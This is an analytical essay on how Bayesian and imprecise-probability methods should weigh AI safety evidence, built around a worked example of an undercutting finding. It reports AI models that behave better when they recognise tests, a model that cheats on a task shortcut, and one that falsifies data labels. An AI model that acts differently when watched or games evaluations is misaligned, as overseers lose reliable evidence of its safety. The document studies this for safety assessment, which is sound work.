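# Imprecise probabilities and model misspecification in updating trust in AI safety evidence

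## One undercutting result and the standard Bayesian response

Companies that build advanced AI systems increasingly have to argue that a system is safe enough to release. Their evidence includes how the system behaved in tests, what researchers found when they looked at its internal workings, and what happened when employees used it. Most of these kinds of evidence have short track records. So when a study shows that one kind can mislead, everybody who relied on it has to decide how much less to trust the tests in the study and all others like them.

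In the standard Bayesian procedure, an evaluator assigns one probability to the claim that the system is safe and another to the claim that this kind of evidence is trustworthy, then revises both by Bayes' rule as findings come in. This is called precise updating because each claim gets a single number. Critics object that the starting probability for a new kind of evidence is arbitrary, since there is no record to base it on, and that the evaluator's list of possible explanations may omit the true one, a fault statisticians call misspecification. The main responses replace the single probability with a set of them, use "robust" methods that limit how far a conclusion can depend on a doubtful assumption, or enlarge the model. All of them start from the standard procedure, so this section explains it first, using an example.

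### Safety cases and categories of evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The form comes from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, where regulators require operators to write one. It breaks a top-level claim into smaller claims, each with its own evidence.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, a language model released in February 2026, has roughly this structure. One of its claims is about what to expect of the model, given experience with earlier models and the incentives in training. Another is about the alignment assessment, a large set of tests and investigations of whether the model pursues goals its developer did not intend. A further claim is that the model could not have undermined that assessment, and Anthropic addresses the model's ability to recognise tests under this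 claim. This last claim is about the evidence and only indirectly about the model's goals. If it is false, the model may still be safe, but the assessment provides little evidence of that.

Other safety cases rely more on a single kind of evidence. In *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a "scheming inability" case. Scheming means knowingly and deceptively pursuing an aim that the developer did not intend. The argument is that a model very likely could not scheme successfully if it failed tests of the abilities it would need. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, proposes a broader set of claims in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). It wants developers to be able to claim that training did not reward subversion, that strong evaluations suggest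 no tendency towards it, that the model never attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect subversive reasoning. Only the second claim rests on evaluations.

A category of evidence consists of items that share a method and so can fail together. Behavioural tests of alignment form one category. In these tests, researchers put a model in an artificial situation, give it an opportunity to misbehave and record what it does. Monitoring of real use is another category. A flaw in the way researchers build artificial situations could spoil hundreds of behavioural tests at once without affecting the monitoring records. Evaluators have to judge how finely to divide the categories, and can do so by asking whether learning that one item had failed would make them suspicious of the next.

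### Rebutting a claim and undercutting its support

The philosopher John Pollock, who studied reasoning that later information can overturn, distinguished two ways of losing a reason for a belief. In his stock example, an object looks red, which is a reason to think that it is red. If a trustworthy person who has handled the object in daylight reports that it is white, the report is a rebutting defeater, a reason to believe the opposite. If a red lamp turns out to be shining on the object, that is what Pollock called an undercutting defeater. White things and red things both look red under a red lamp, so the object's appearance is no longer a reason to think that it is red, but the lamp is no reason to think that it is white.

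If a model deletes a customer's records during ordinary work, that rebuts the claim in a safety case that the model is safe for that work. A study showing that models behave better when they recognise a test is an undercutting result, because it weakens the link between test results and the claim without itself showing that the claim is false.

Real findings often mix rebutting and undercutting evidence. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports a quick experiment with two of Anthropic's models. The task contained a tempting shortcut, and Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs. When the prompt opened with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The 34% is rebutting evidence against any claim that the model does not cheat. The gap between 34% and 7% is undercutting evidence, because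 it suggests that low cheating rates in recognisable tests are partly due to the model recognising the test. peralice called the work very tentative, and it covers only one environment. The same line made almost no difference for the preceding version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%), so a result about one model may not hold even for a closely related one.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It has become the standard reason for doubting behavioural tests of alignment, and in 2026 it led an outside evaluator to discount its own results on two leading models.

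The first was Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released with the model, Apollo Research received two early versions in late January. In preliminary testing it found no egregious misalignment, but the model's output often mentioned that it was being tested. Apollo judged that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken significant time, and it declined to give a formal assessment. The statement Apollo co-wrote concludes that these tests "should not provide evidence for or against" the model's alignment.

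The second was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, describes three days of testing by Apollo across six environments built to tempt a model into deception or sabotage. In one, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high setting of reasoning effort and in 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the limited time for testing, low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

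The two statements differ in strength. In February Apollo gave its results no weight in either direction. In September it declined to give them *substantial* weight, cited the short testing window as a second reason, and referred only to low rates of misbehaviour. The 17 falsified labels are still recorded as misbehaviour.

One possible remedy is to discard the runs in which a model mentions the test. OpenAI tried something like this in a separate exercise, where it replayed about 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra in place of the original model. Astra drew 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded cases in which either model showed verbal signs of awareness, the gap was about 57%. This supports the comparison, but the exclusion deals only with awareness that a model puts into words.

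A model can recognize an evaluation without mentioning it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also tested Opus 4.6, found that the model mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, against about 11% for its two predecessors, so a filter on what the model wrote would have shown awareness falling. But when the institute showed the model a real conversation and a simulated one and asked which was the evaluation, it chose correctly 80% of the time, better than either predecessor (62% and 72%).

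Later documents give no sign that the problem has eased. In June 2026, in the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic called rates of evaluation awareness significant and "not always verbalized". In November, OpenAI reported more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes that passage as a reason to expect future versions to be aware at all times unless OpenAI changes course. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states and found that awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) collected those figures and fairly objected that they show how often awareness mattered, but give little idea of in which direction it changed the model's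 behaviour, or by how much.

That complaint is central because the size of an undercut depends on how much behaviour changes. So far, developers and evaluators have mostly expressed that size in words. Apollo wrote of evidence that is not "substantial". In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Readers can see that the estimate rose, but it is harder to tell how much it rose or whether that was the right amount.

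### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.7 corresponds to odds of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

Let S be the claim that a system is safe and E the finding that it passed its tests. The rule is then

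odds on S after E = odds on S before E × P(E | S) / P(E | not S)

where P(E | S) means the probability of E if S is true. The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the finding is under one hypothesis than under the other. If safe systems pass nine times as often as unsafe ones, a pass multiplies the odds by nine. If both pass equally often, the ratio is 1 and a pass changes nothing, however impressive the test looked.

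Nobody knows exactly how often safe and unsafe systems pass behavioural tests of alignment, so an evaluator can't stop here. The likelihood ratio depends on whether the tests work, and the evaluator is uncertain about that too.

### Two models of an unreliable source

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), gave a simple treatment of this second uncertainty. They add a proposition R, that the source of a report is reliable. A reliable source reports the truth. An unreliable source behaves like a randomising device: it gives a positive report with a fixed probability, *a*, whether or not the claim is true. Applied to tests, with a pass as the positive report:

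| | Chance of a pass if the system is safe | Chance of a pass if the system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Category reliable (R) | 1 | 0 |
| Category unreliable (not R) | *a* | *a* |

Write *r* for the evaluator's probability that the category is reliable, and assume for now that *r* is the same for safe and unsafe systems. A safe system then passes with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*a*, and an unsafe one with probability (1 − *r*)*a*. Dividing the one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of a pass:

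1 + [*r* / (1 − *r*)] / *a*

The formula divides the odds that the category is reliable by *a*, then adds one. A pass is stronger evidence when we trust the category more. It is also stronger when *a* is smaller, because broken tests then produce passes less often.

Bovens and Hartmann's unreliable category, with a high *a*, fits evaluation awareness quite well, because a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them will nearly always pass, whatever it would do elsewhere. Their reliable category fits real tests less well, because it assumes a source that never makes mistakes, and even tests that work make some.

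Erik Olsson's model, which he developed with Staffan Angere to simulate how people exchange information, replaces the two types of source with a continuous range. A source's chance of reporting truly can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the evaluator has a probability distribution over that range. A source at 1 is always right, and one at 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. A source below 0.5 tends to be wrong, so a positive report from it is evidence against the claim. If the mean of the evaluator's distribution is *t*, a positive report has a likelihood ratio of *t* / (1 − *t*), which is below 1 when *t* is below 0.5.

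The models therefore differ in how far distrust of a test can change the effect of a pass. In an invented example, an evaluator starts with a probability of 0.7 that a system is safe and comes to believe that the tests give the right answer only 30% of the time. Under Olsson's model, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.3/0.7, so the probability of safety drops to 0.5 after a pass. Under Bovens and Hartmann's model, a pass can never count against safety, because the model cannot represent a test that unsafe systems pass more often than safe ones.

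### The example, step by step

The example applies Bovens and Hartmann's model to one system and one undercutting result. Every figure in it is invented.

An evaluator begins with P(S) = 0.7, based on evidence such as the record of earlier models. The evaluator also sets a reliability prior of P(R) = 0.8, which is the probability assigned to a category of evidence being reliable before its record is known. An unreliable test passes a system with probability *a* = 0.9.

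A safe system passes with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98. An unsafe one passes only if the category is unreliable, so its probability of passing is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The likelihood ratio is 0.98/0.18, or 5.44. Multiplying the starting odds of 2.33 by 5.44 gives 12.7, so the pass raises P(S) from 0.7 to 0.927.

A new study then shows that models of this kind behave better when they recognise a test (finding U). The evaluator gives U a probability of 0.12 if the category is unreliable and 0.03 if it is reliable. Both probabilities are low because researchers may never run the study, or may run it badly. Only the ratio of the two probabilities affects the update, so 0.4 and 0.1 would give the same result. U is four times as probable if the category is unreliable, so it divides the odds on R by four, from 0.8/0.2 = 4 to 1. P(R) therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

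With trust reduced to P(R) = 0.5, a safe system passes with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 and an unsafe one with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The likelihood ratio for the same pass therefore falls from 5.44 to 2.11. Multiplying the same starting odds of 2.33 by this ratio gives odds of 4.93, or a probability of 0.831 that the system is safe.

So the undercutting result lowers P(S) from 0.927 to 0.831, reversing a little over two fifths of the increase from the pass.

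One can check the calculation by taking the initial probability of each of the four possible situations and multiplying it by the chance of each finding in that situation.

| Situation (invented figures) | At the start | After the pass | After the pass and U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, category reliable | 0.56 | × 1 = 0.56 | × 0.03 = 0.01680 |
| Safe, category unreliable | 0.14 | × 0.9 = 0.126 | × 0.12 = 0.01512 |
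| Unsafe, category reliable | 0.24 | × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe, category unreliable | 0.06 | × 0.9 = 0.054 | × 0.12 = 0.00648 |
| Total | 1 | 0.74 | 0.0384 |
| P(S): safe rows as a share of the total | 0.7 | 0.927 | 0.831 |
| P(R): reliable rows as a share of the total | 0.8 | 0.757 | 0.438 |

P(R) is below 0.5 in the last row, although U alone brings it to 0.5, because the pass is also evidence about the tests. A reliable category would pass this system with probability 0.7, the chance that it is safe, while an unreliable one would pass it with probability 0.9. A pass is therefore slightly more likely from an unreliable category, so it lowers P(R) a little, with or without U. The formula for how strongly a pass supports safety should still use 0.5, the probability of reliability given U alone. The formula and the table give the same P(S), whichever finding is taken first.

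This analysis relies on two independence assumptions. First, S and R are independent before any findings, so learning whether the tests work would not by itself change the probability that the system is safe. Second, U depends only on R, so once the evaluator knows whether the category is reliable, the study provides no further information about the system or its pass. Without the pass, U would therefore leave P(S) at exactly 0.7, as a pure undercutter should.

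U also weakens bad news. If the system had *failed* its tests, P(S) would have fallen to 0.054, and U would then have raised it to 0.175. In a similar case, the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked outside targets in simulated cybersecurity exercises. The institute added, in the statement OpenAI published, that this finding would be notably weaker evidence about real situations if Astra attacked only when it correctly reasoned that the targets were simulated.

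### Why one result reaches every item in a category

In the example, R applies to the whole category of tests, so a study of some tests can change the weight of others that nobody has re-examined. Suppose another developer's system has passed tests of the same kind, and the evaluator began with the same probabilities for it. Its P(S) also falls from 0.927 to 0.831 when the evaluator learns U, although nobody has learned anything new about that system. The study changed P(R), which affects the weight of every pass in the category.

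Sharing also changes what repetition is worth. Let the original system pass a second test.

| Evidence for S (invented figures) | P(S) before U | P(S) after U |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 0.927 | 0.831 |
| Two passes, same category | 0.933 | 0.839 |
| Ten passes, same category | 0.967 | 0.900 |
| Two passes, separate categories, U affecting only one | 0.986 | 0.964 |

A second pass from the same category adds almost nothing, because the evaluator's main worry is that the whole category is broken, and broken tests usually pass twice. A second pass from a category with its own, independent reliability does far more, and it also protects the conclusion against U. (Bovens and Hartmann showed that this advantage of varied evidence can reverse, when the evaluator starts out distrustful and unreliable sources seldom give positive reports. Neither condition holds here.)

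Even the ten-pass row overstates the evidence for S. It treats passes from an unreliable category as independent, each with probability 0.9, so a run of passes becomes less likely as it gets longer. But a model that recognises one test in a series will probably recognise the rest. If it would pass either all ten tests or none, ten passes provide exactly as much evidence as one, and P(S) returns to 0.927 before U and 0.831 after.

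The shared variable also has a harsher consequence. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a reliable category never passes an unsafe system, so if one system passes and later proves unsafe, P(R) falls to zero and every other pass in the category stops being evidence of safety. Hardly anyone would reason that way about real tests. The result is this severe because the model treats reliability as perfection, and allowing reliable tests a small error rate would soften it. The contrast peralice draws between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 is also a reason to ask whether R should cover so many systems, since a category can work reasonably well for one model and be compromised for the next.

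### Why total distrust leads back to 0.7

Suppose the undercutting evidence becomes overwhelming and P(R) falls to zero. Safe and unsafe systems now both pass with probability 0.9. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so the odds stay at their prior value and P(S) is 0.7, as if the evaluator had never seen the tests.

It is tempting to expect something worse, as if a discredited argument for safety were an argument for danger. But the 0.7 never depended on the tests. It came from other considerations, and U did not touch them. All that U can take away is what the pass had contributed, the step from 0.7 to 0.927. Rebutting evidence has no such floor, and the difference grows with the strength of the finding (the figures are again invented):

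| Strength of the finding | Undercutting: more probable if the category is unreliable | Rebutting: more probable if the system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | P(S) = 0.831 | P(S) = 0.761 |
| 40 times | P(S) = 0.722 | P(S) = 0.241 |

Apollo's statement on Opus 4.6 amounts to total distrust in this sense. An evaluator who accepts it should assign Apollo's preliminary tests a likelihood ratio of 1 and rely on the remaining evidence. Anthropic's remaining evidence included reports from pilot users, a review of training data and its own automated audits, and the company went ahead with the release. Some of that evidence comes from tests that the model might also recognise, so an evaluator must decide how much of it shares a reliability variable with Apollo's work.

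The floor at 0.7 depends on S and R being independent, and they may not be, because whatever makes a model good at recognising tests might also make it more likely to be unsafe. Suppose the evaluator thinks that the category is reliable with probability 0.86 for safe systems and 0.66 for unsafe ones, which still averages to 0.8. The pass now raises P(S) to only 0.883, and U lowers it to 0.722. Total distrust of the category would lower P(S) to 0.49, well below the earlier floor. Unreliable tests are now mild evidence that the system is unsafe, so U is partly a rebuttal as well as an undercutter.

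## Are reliability priors for new kinds of evidence arbitrary?

Every result in the example depends on the reliability prior of 0.8, and nothing about the tests required that figure. An evaluator could look up how often a test with a long history had been correct. Behavioural tests of alignment have very little such history, because hardly anyone can say which of the systems that passed were safe.

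Critics of precise updating argue that if no record can fix the prior, reasonable evaluators will choose different priors and reach different verdicts from the same findings. They conclude that anyone who reports a single figure, such as 0.831, claims to know more than anyone does.

### Three priors, one undercutting result

Take three evaluators who share every assumption in the example except the reliability prior.

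| Reliability prior (invented figures) | P(S) after the pass | P(R) after U alone | P(S) after the pass and U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.831 | 0.200 | 0.749 |
| 0.8 | 0.927 | 0.500 | 0.831 |
| 0.95 | 0.981 | 0.826 | 0.936 |

The study lowers P(S) to 0.831 for the evaluator whose prior was 0.8, the same value that the evaluator whose prior was 0.5 held before the study. Choosing one of those priors over the other therefore changes P(S) as much as the undercutting result does. The study also widens the gap between the highest and lowest P(S) from 0.150 to 0.187. With any release threshold between 0.75 and 0.93, the most trusting evaluator would accept the system and the most sceptical would reject it.

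Some Bayesians see nothing wrong with that, because they take a probability to measure how strongly one person believes something, and people may reasonably differ. That is a fair answer for someone placing a private bet, but readers of a safety case have to rely on a figure somebody else chose. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, point out that outsiders will find it hard to trust figures they cannot reproduce, and that developers arguing for their own systems are prone to motivated reasoning. In the example, a developer that moved its reliability prior from 0.8 to 0.95 would raise P(S) by ten percentage points without running any tests.

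### Whether data wash the prior out

The standard reply is that the choice of prior hardly matters in the long run, because differences between priors "wash out" as shared evidence accumulates. Stewart and Nielsen, in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, call this a pillar of Bayesian philosophy and note that Bayesians often use it to answer the charge of subjectivity.

In the example, more evidence can remove almost all of the evaluators' disagreement. Suppose that more studies like U appear, each independent of the others and four times more probable if the category is unreliable than if it is reliable. The evaluators' values of P(S) are 0.704, 0.714 and 0.756 after three such studies, and 0.700, 0.701 and 0.704 after five.

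But this relies on the evaluators agreeing about the factor of four. That figure compares how often researchers would get such a result if the tests worked and if they were broken, and a new category has no record from which to estimate that either. The five studies would also have to be independent, but studies that share a method can fail together, just as tests can.

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known general theorem on when different priors lead to similar forecasts. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* gives a version in which two people with different priors watch the same endless stream of data. If neither rules out anything the other considers possible, both assign probability one to their forecasts of the rest of the stream becoming arbitrarily close.

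The theorem sets no limit on how long this will take. In a simulation from the lecture, one person initially expects a coin to land heads 11% of the time and another expects 89%, while the actual rate is 65%. After 600 flips, the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23, which is still large. Evaluators of a new kind of AI evidence may have only a handful of relevant studies. As Stewart and Nielsen acknowledge, disagreement that vanishes in the limit can still persist over a finite period or even grow, as it did when the three evaluators learned U.

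A more basic limitation is that the theorem only covers forecasts of the data stream. If the stream consists of test results, the two people will come to agree about future test results. The theorem does not imply that they will agree about whether the systems are safe, unless someone eventually finds out and the answer becomes part of the stream.

### A test with no gold standard

Epidemiologists face the same difficulty when they have no "gold standard", meaning a reference test of known accuracy against which to check the one they use. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, set out the problem for a single imperfect test. The share of animals that test positive is

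sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

where prevalence is the share that really have the disease, sensitivity is the chance that a diseased animal tests positive, and specificity is the chance that a healthy one tests negative. The equation has three unknowns, and the survey supplies one number.

In their example, 15 of 50 subjects (30%) test positive. If the test is perfect, the prevalence is 30%. If it catches 60% of cases and never raises a false alarm, the prevalence is 50%. If it catches 90% of cases and raises a false alarm for 20% of healthy subjects, the prevalence is about 14%. All three accounts fit the data equally well. Testing 50,000 subjects would give a very precise estimate of the positive rate but would not help choose between the accounts. Statisticians call such unknown quantities non-identifiable.

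Testing more populations with the same test does not help, because each new population adds one positive rate and one unknown prevalence. Adding a second test can help. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland*, a study of tests for a tapeworm, gives Hui and Walter's general condition that R tests require at least R / (2^(R−1) − 1) populations. Two tests therefore require two populations, and three tests require one. With a single test the denominator is zero, so no number of populations is enough.

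An AI evaluator could try to follow this recipe by combining behavioural tests with, say, readings of a model's internal states. The recipe assumes that the tests err independently, which Lewis and Torgerson consider tenable only for tests based on different biology, such as dissection and a DNA test. Behavioural tests and internal readings might be different enough, but two sets of behavioural tests would not be if a model can recognise both. The recipe also assumes that each test is equally accurate in every population, although accuracy depends on the population, according to the tutorial. It also performs very poorly when the populations have similar prevalence, which may well be the case for successive models from the same developer.

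A Bayesian can always get an answer from one test and one population by supplying priors for the unknowns. Lewis and Torgerson allow this only if the analyst can justify the priors robustly, because "some arbitrary guess" could strongly influence the result. The evaluator must therefore still answer the critics' complaint that the priors are arbitrary. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) applies the saying "there is no Bayesian free lunch" to such cases, where the analysis runs but the data are uninformative about some of its quantities. Data can shift beliefs about a non-identifiable quantity if the analyst's prior links it to something the data reveal, but *Bayesian sensitivity analysis for a missing data model* (2023) explains that some uncertainty about it remains however many observations arrive.

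The running example shows what this means for R. Suppose that 1,000 systems take the tests and 900 pass (the figures are invented). In Bovens and Hartmann's model, in which a reliable category passes exactly the safe systems, this result could mean either that the tests work and 90% of the systems are safe, or that the tests are broken and pass 90% of systems whether or not they are safe.

Two evaluators both assign a prior of 0.8 to R, the hypothesis that a category of tests is reliable, and then see 90% of systems pass. The first has no idea what share of systems is safe, but expects unreliable tests to pass between 80% and 100% of them. For this evaluator, the result is five times as probable if the category is unreliable, so P(R) falls to 0.444. The second is confident that between 80% and 100% of systems are safe, but has no idea how often unreliable tests pass systems. For this evaluator,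 the result is five times as probable if the category is reliable, so P(R) rises to 0.952. Both now expect about 90% of future systems to pass, and a million more results at that rate would not reduce their disagreement about R.

### Lasting disagreement about what signals mean

These two evaluators satisfy the conditions of Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, and their forecasts of test results merge, but they never agree on what the results mean. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) built a general theory on this distinction in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, and showed that very small doubts about what signals mean can be enough to keep people from agreeing.

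In the standard model, two people watch a long series of signals about whether A or B is true. Both know the exact probability that a signal is correct, which is above one half, so they both learn the truth and end up agreeing. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) calls such a fixed belief about the signals "dogmatic".

Acemoglu and his co-authors then make the two people slightly less dogmatic. Each is almost sure that signals are right at a rate within some very narrow band, but allows a tiny probability that they carry no information. The two bands lie close together without overlapping. If the observed rate falls inside one person's band, that person becomes nearly certain which state is true. The other sees a rate that should hardly ever occur, concludes that the signals are uninformative, and goes back to the prior. Both expected to learn the truth, but if they started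 with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 for A, their final beliefs differ by at least 1/3 whatever the signals turn out to be, even as the initial doubt shrinks towards zero.

More evidence of the same kind can count against the conclusion it first supported. In one of their illustrations, inspectors who find nuclear residue at three sites in a country have strong evidence of a secret weapons programme. If they find it everywhere they look, they should start to suspect their instruments. An evaluator might likewise start to suspect the alignment tests if every system from every developer passed all of them.

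The result shows that a suitably chosen small doubt can break down agreement. Whether it does depends on how the evaluators treat very surprising frequencies. In the cases Acemoglu and colleagues analyse, disagreement survives when the probability of surprises falls off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, and disappears when it falls off quickly, as in a normal distribution. They also prove that when the doubt is small, beliefs stay close together for a long middle period before they separate, so evaluators who were nearly sure how their tests worked could ignore the problem in practice. But doubts about alignment tests are large, and with doubts of that size the disagreement in the 1,000-system example arises without a specially chosen doubt.

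### Borrowing a record from elsewhere

Data on older categories of evidence may settle how reliable a new category is when data on the new one cannot. This is reasoning from a reference class, a group of similar cases whose outcomes are known. Barrett and his co-authors describe a weather forecaster whose predictions of sunshine have been wrong one time in twenty. The forecaster can be 95% confident in the next such prediction if past performance is a guide to future performance.

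Someone has to choose a reference class for a new category of evidence, and that choice largely determines the reliability prior. For example, behavioural tests of alignment resemble tests of AI capabilities, personality questionnaires given to job applicants, and inspections that a factory knows about in advance. Each would suggest a different prior.

A hierarchical prior can make this borrowing more systematic. The evaluator treats each category's reliability as a draw from a population of categories, and learns about that population from the categories with a known record. Suppose that seven of ten earlier kinds of evaluation evidence proved reliable (again, invented figures). One evaluator starts with no view about the population, which amounts to a reliability prior of 0.5, and after seeing the record moves to 8/12, or 0.667, for the new category. Another starts at 0.8, as firmly as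 if they had already seen ten other categories, eight of them reliable, and moves to 15/20, or 0.75. After the pass and U, their values of P(S) are 0.784 and 0.811. Without the record, they would have been 0.749 and 0.831.

So the record removes about two thirds of the disagreement, but only if the new category is like the old ones. We have a specific reason to doubt that here because few of the older tests had a subject that could recognise the test and change its behaviour. Using the record also requires knowing that seven of the ten categories proved reliable, which takes the ground truth that was missing.

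### Planting flaws to create ground truth

Researchers can create some cases where they know the right answer by training a model to have a particular flaw, such as a hidden goal. They then check whether the tests find the flaw.

In their tutorial, Lewis and Torgerson distinguish a test's analytical accuracy, which is how well it performs in the laboratory on samples whose disease status is usually known, from its diagnostic accuracy, which is how well it performs on subjects drawn from the population of interest. High analytical accuracy does not guarantee high diagnostic accuracy, and they advise considerable caution with test manufacturers' figures. Tests on planted flaws measure something like analytical accuracy.

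Many developers use one language model as a "judge" to mark another's output. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a way to correct for the judge's mistakes, using a sample that people have also marked. If the judge rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones, a raw score of 60% corresponds to a true score of 50%.

The correction assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same on whatever it marks next. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) examines what happens when they change. It cites an analysis of a public benchmark in which three judges recognised 84–88% of successes among the shortest task records but only 18–48% among the longest. In the paper's own partly simulated benchmark of four AI agents, correcting every agent with the same error rates left a bias of up to 0.245, and the resulting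 95% intervals contained the true value 1.6% of the time. When people marked a random sample of each agent's work, the largest bias fell below 0.003.

That remedy works because a person can tell whether an agent completed a task, but nobody can mark a random sample of new AI systems as safe or unsafe. When the marked sample does not cover some of the new material, Ameur and colleagues recommend reporting a range. In one of their examples, the sample did not cover a fifth of the cases, and the data were consistent with any success rate from 0.445 to 0.645. The true rate was 0.525. Applying the known error rates to the uncovered cases gave 0.431, which is below the range.

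A record on planted flaws is still better than no record. Suppose that the tests catch 19 of 20 planted flaws. An evaluator who started at 0.5 decides that the reliability prior should be 0.95 if natural flaws resemble planted ones, and should stay at 0.5 if they do not. If the chance of resemblance is 20%, P(S) after the pass and U is 0.766. If it is 80%, P(S) is 0.863 (all figures invented). The evaluator now has to judge resemblance instead of reliability, which may be easier to debate because researchers can vary how they plant flaws and see whether the results change. The hardest case is a model that conceals its flaw only when it recognises a test, because catching models that don't try to conceal their flaws is weak evidence that the tests would catch one that does.

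### Asking experts, or simulated experts

When engineers lack records, they often ask experts, using structured elicitation to limit the influence of any one person. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise. Barrett and colleagues tried this with language models as the experts, hoping for estimates that others could reproduce. They ran 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned them 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies revised their estimates over up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation fell below ten percentage points.

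The researchers first tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters: its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. They then asked it for the probabilities of eight reasons for doubting a safety case on cyber misuse. It gave seven of them between 62% and 73%, and gave 19% to the possibility that models scheme and evade fine-tuning. Over ten repetitions, the standard deviations were between four and seven percentage points.

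This consistency answers the complaint that nobody else could reproduce the figures, but it is weaker evidence that the figures are right. Fifty copies of one model share the same training, whatever roles they play, so they can all be wrong in the same way. The researchers could check the panel's calibration on the Metaculus questions because the answers were known by the time of the trial, but nobody can yet do that for the question of whether models scheme.

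The same work shows how accurate such figures would need to be. Barrett and his co-authors examined one claim from the safety case, that the developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. The claim holds only if all seven of its components hold. If the components are independent and each has probability *p*, the claim has probability *p*⁷, so each component needs a probability of 99.3% for the claim to reach 95%. A more cautious method adds up the probabilities that each component fails and subtracts the total from one. It gives almost the same requirement, since 7 × 0.7% is about 5%.

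Confidence of 99% in each of the seven components gives 93% confidence in the overall claim, while 95% in each gives only 70%. Experts who cannot say whether their confidence in a component is 95% or 99% therefore cannot say whether the claim is well supported. The calculation assumes that the claim depends on every component. The researchers note that several diverse arguments for the same claim might support it better, and that their method penalises a more thorough case because every extra step adds doubt. But the fragment was only a small part of one safety case, and they expected the full argument to be harder still.

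### Words in place of numbers

Barrett later led an outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another reviewer, Robin Bloomfield, had helped create the method of assessing confidence that both projects used. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) asked of each claim whether the evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. A likelihood ratio expresses this comparison as a number, but they gave no point estimates in their main text because they considered the necessary figures "highly subjective" and the items of evidence overlapped. They also thought more precise arithmetic would not resolve the main disputes, which were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would carry over to real use.

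The reviewers instead sorted the evidence into five grades: strong, moderate or weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation. They graded the stealth tests as moderate confirmation that the model did not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak confirmation that it lacked such stealth in the form that would matter in real use. They gave the same two grades to the tests of situational awareness, the model's knowledge of its own circumstances and ability to use it. Nine of these eleven tests were variations on one pattern, in which the model had to realise that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers declined to count the eleven as separate pieces of evidence.

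The grades show that the argument is weak at the step from test results to real use, and they do so without a made-up number. However, the two people who weighed the evidence found the process valuable but its outputs "were not directly useful".

One reason may be that Bayes' rule cannot take a word as input. In the example, "weak confirmation" raises P(S) from 0.7 to 0.778 if it means a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and to 0.875 if it means a ratio of 3. A reader who must decide about release, or revise the verdict when a result like U comes in, still has to choose a number or work with the whole range.

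## Sets of probabilities in place of a single one

An evaluator who cannot justify a single probability can use a range. The theory of imprecise probability generalizes this by replacing the evaluator's single probability function with a set of them.

### Credal sets and the generalised Bayes rule

A probability function gives a probability to every proposition under consideration. A credal set is a set of probability functions that together represent one evaluator's beliefs. The smallest probability that any member of the set gives a proposition is its lower probability, and the largest is its upper probability. If the lower probability that a system is safe is 0.7, the upper probability that it is unsafe is 0.3, because the function that gives the lowest probability to the system being safe also gives the highest probability to it being unsafe.

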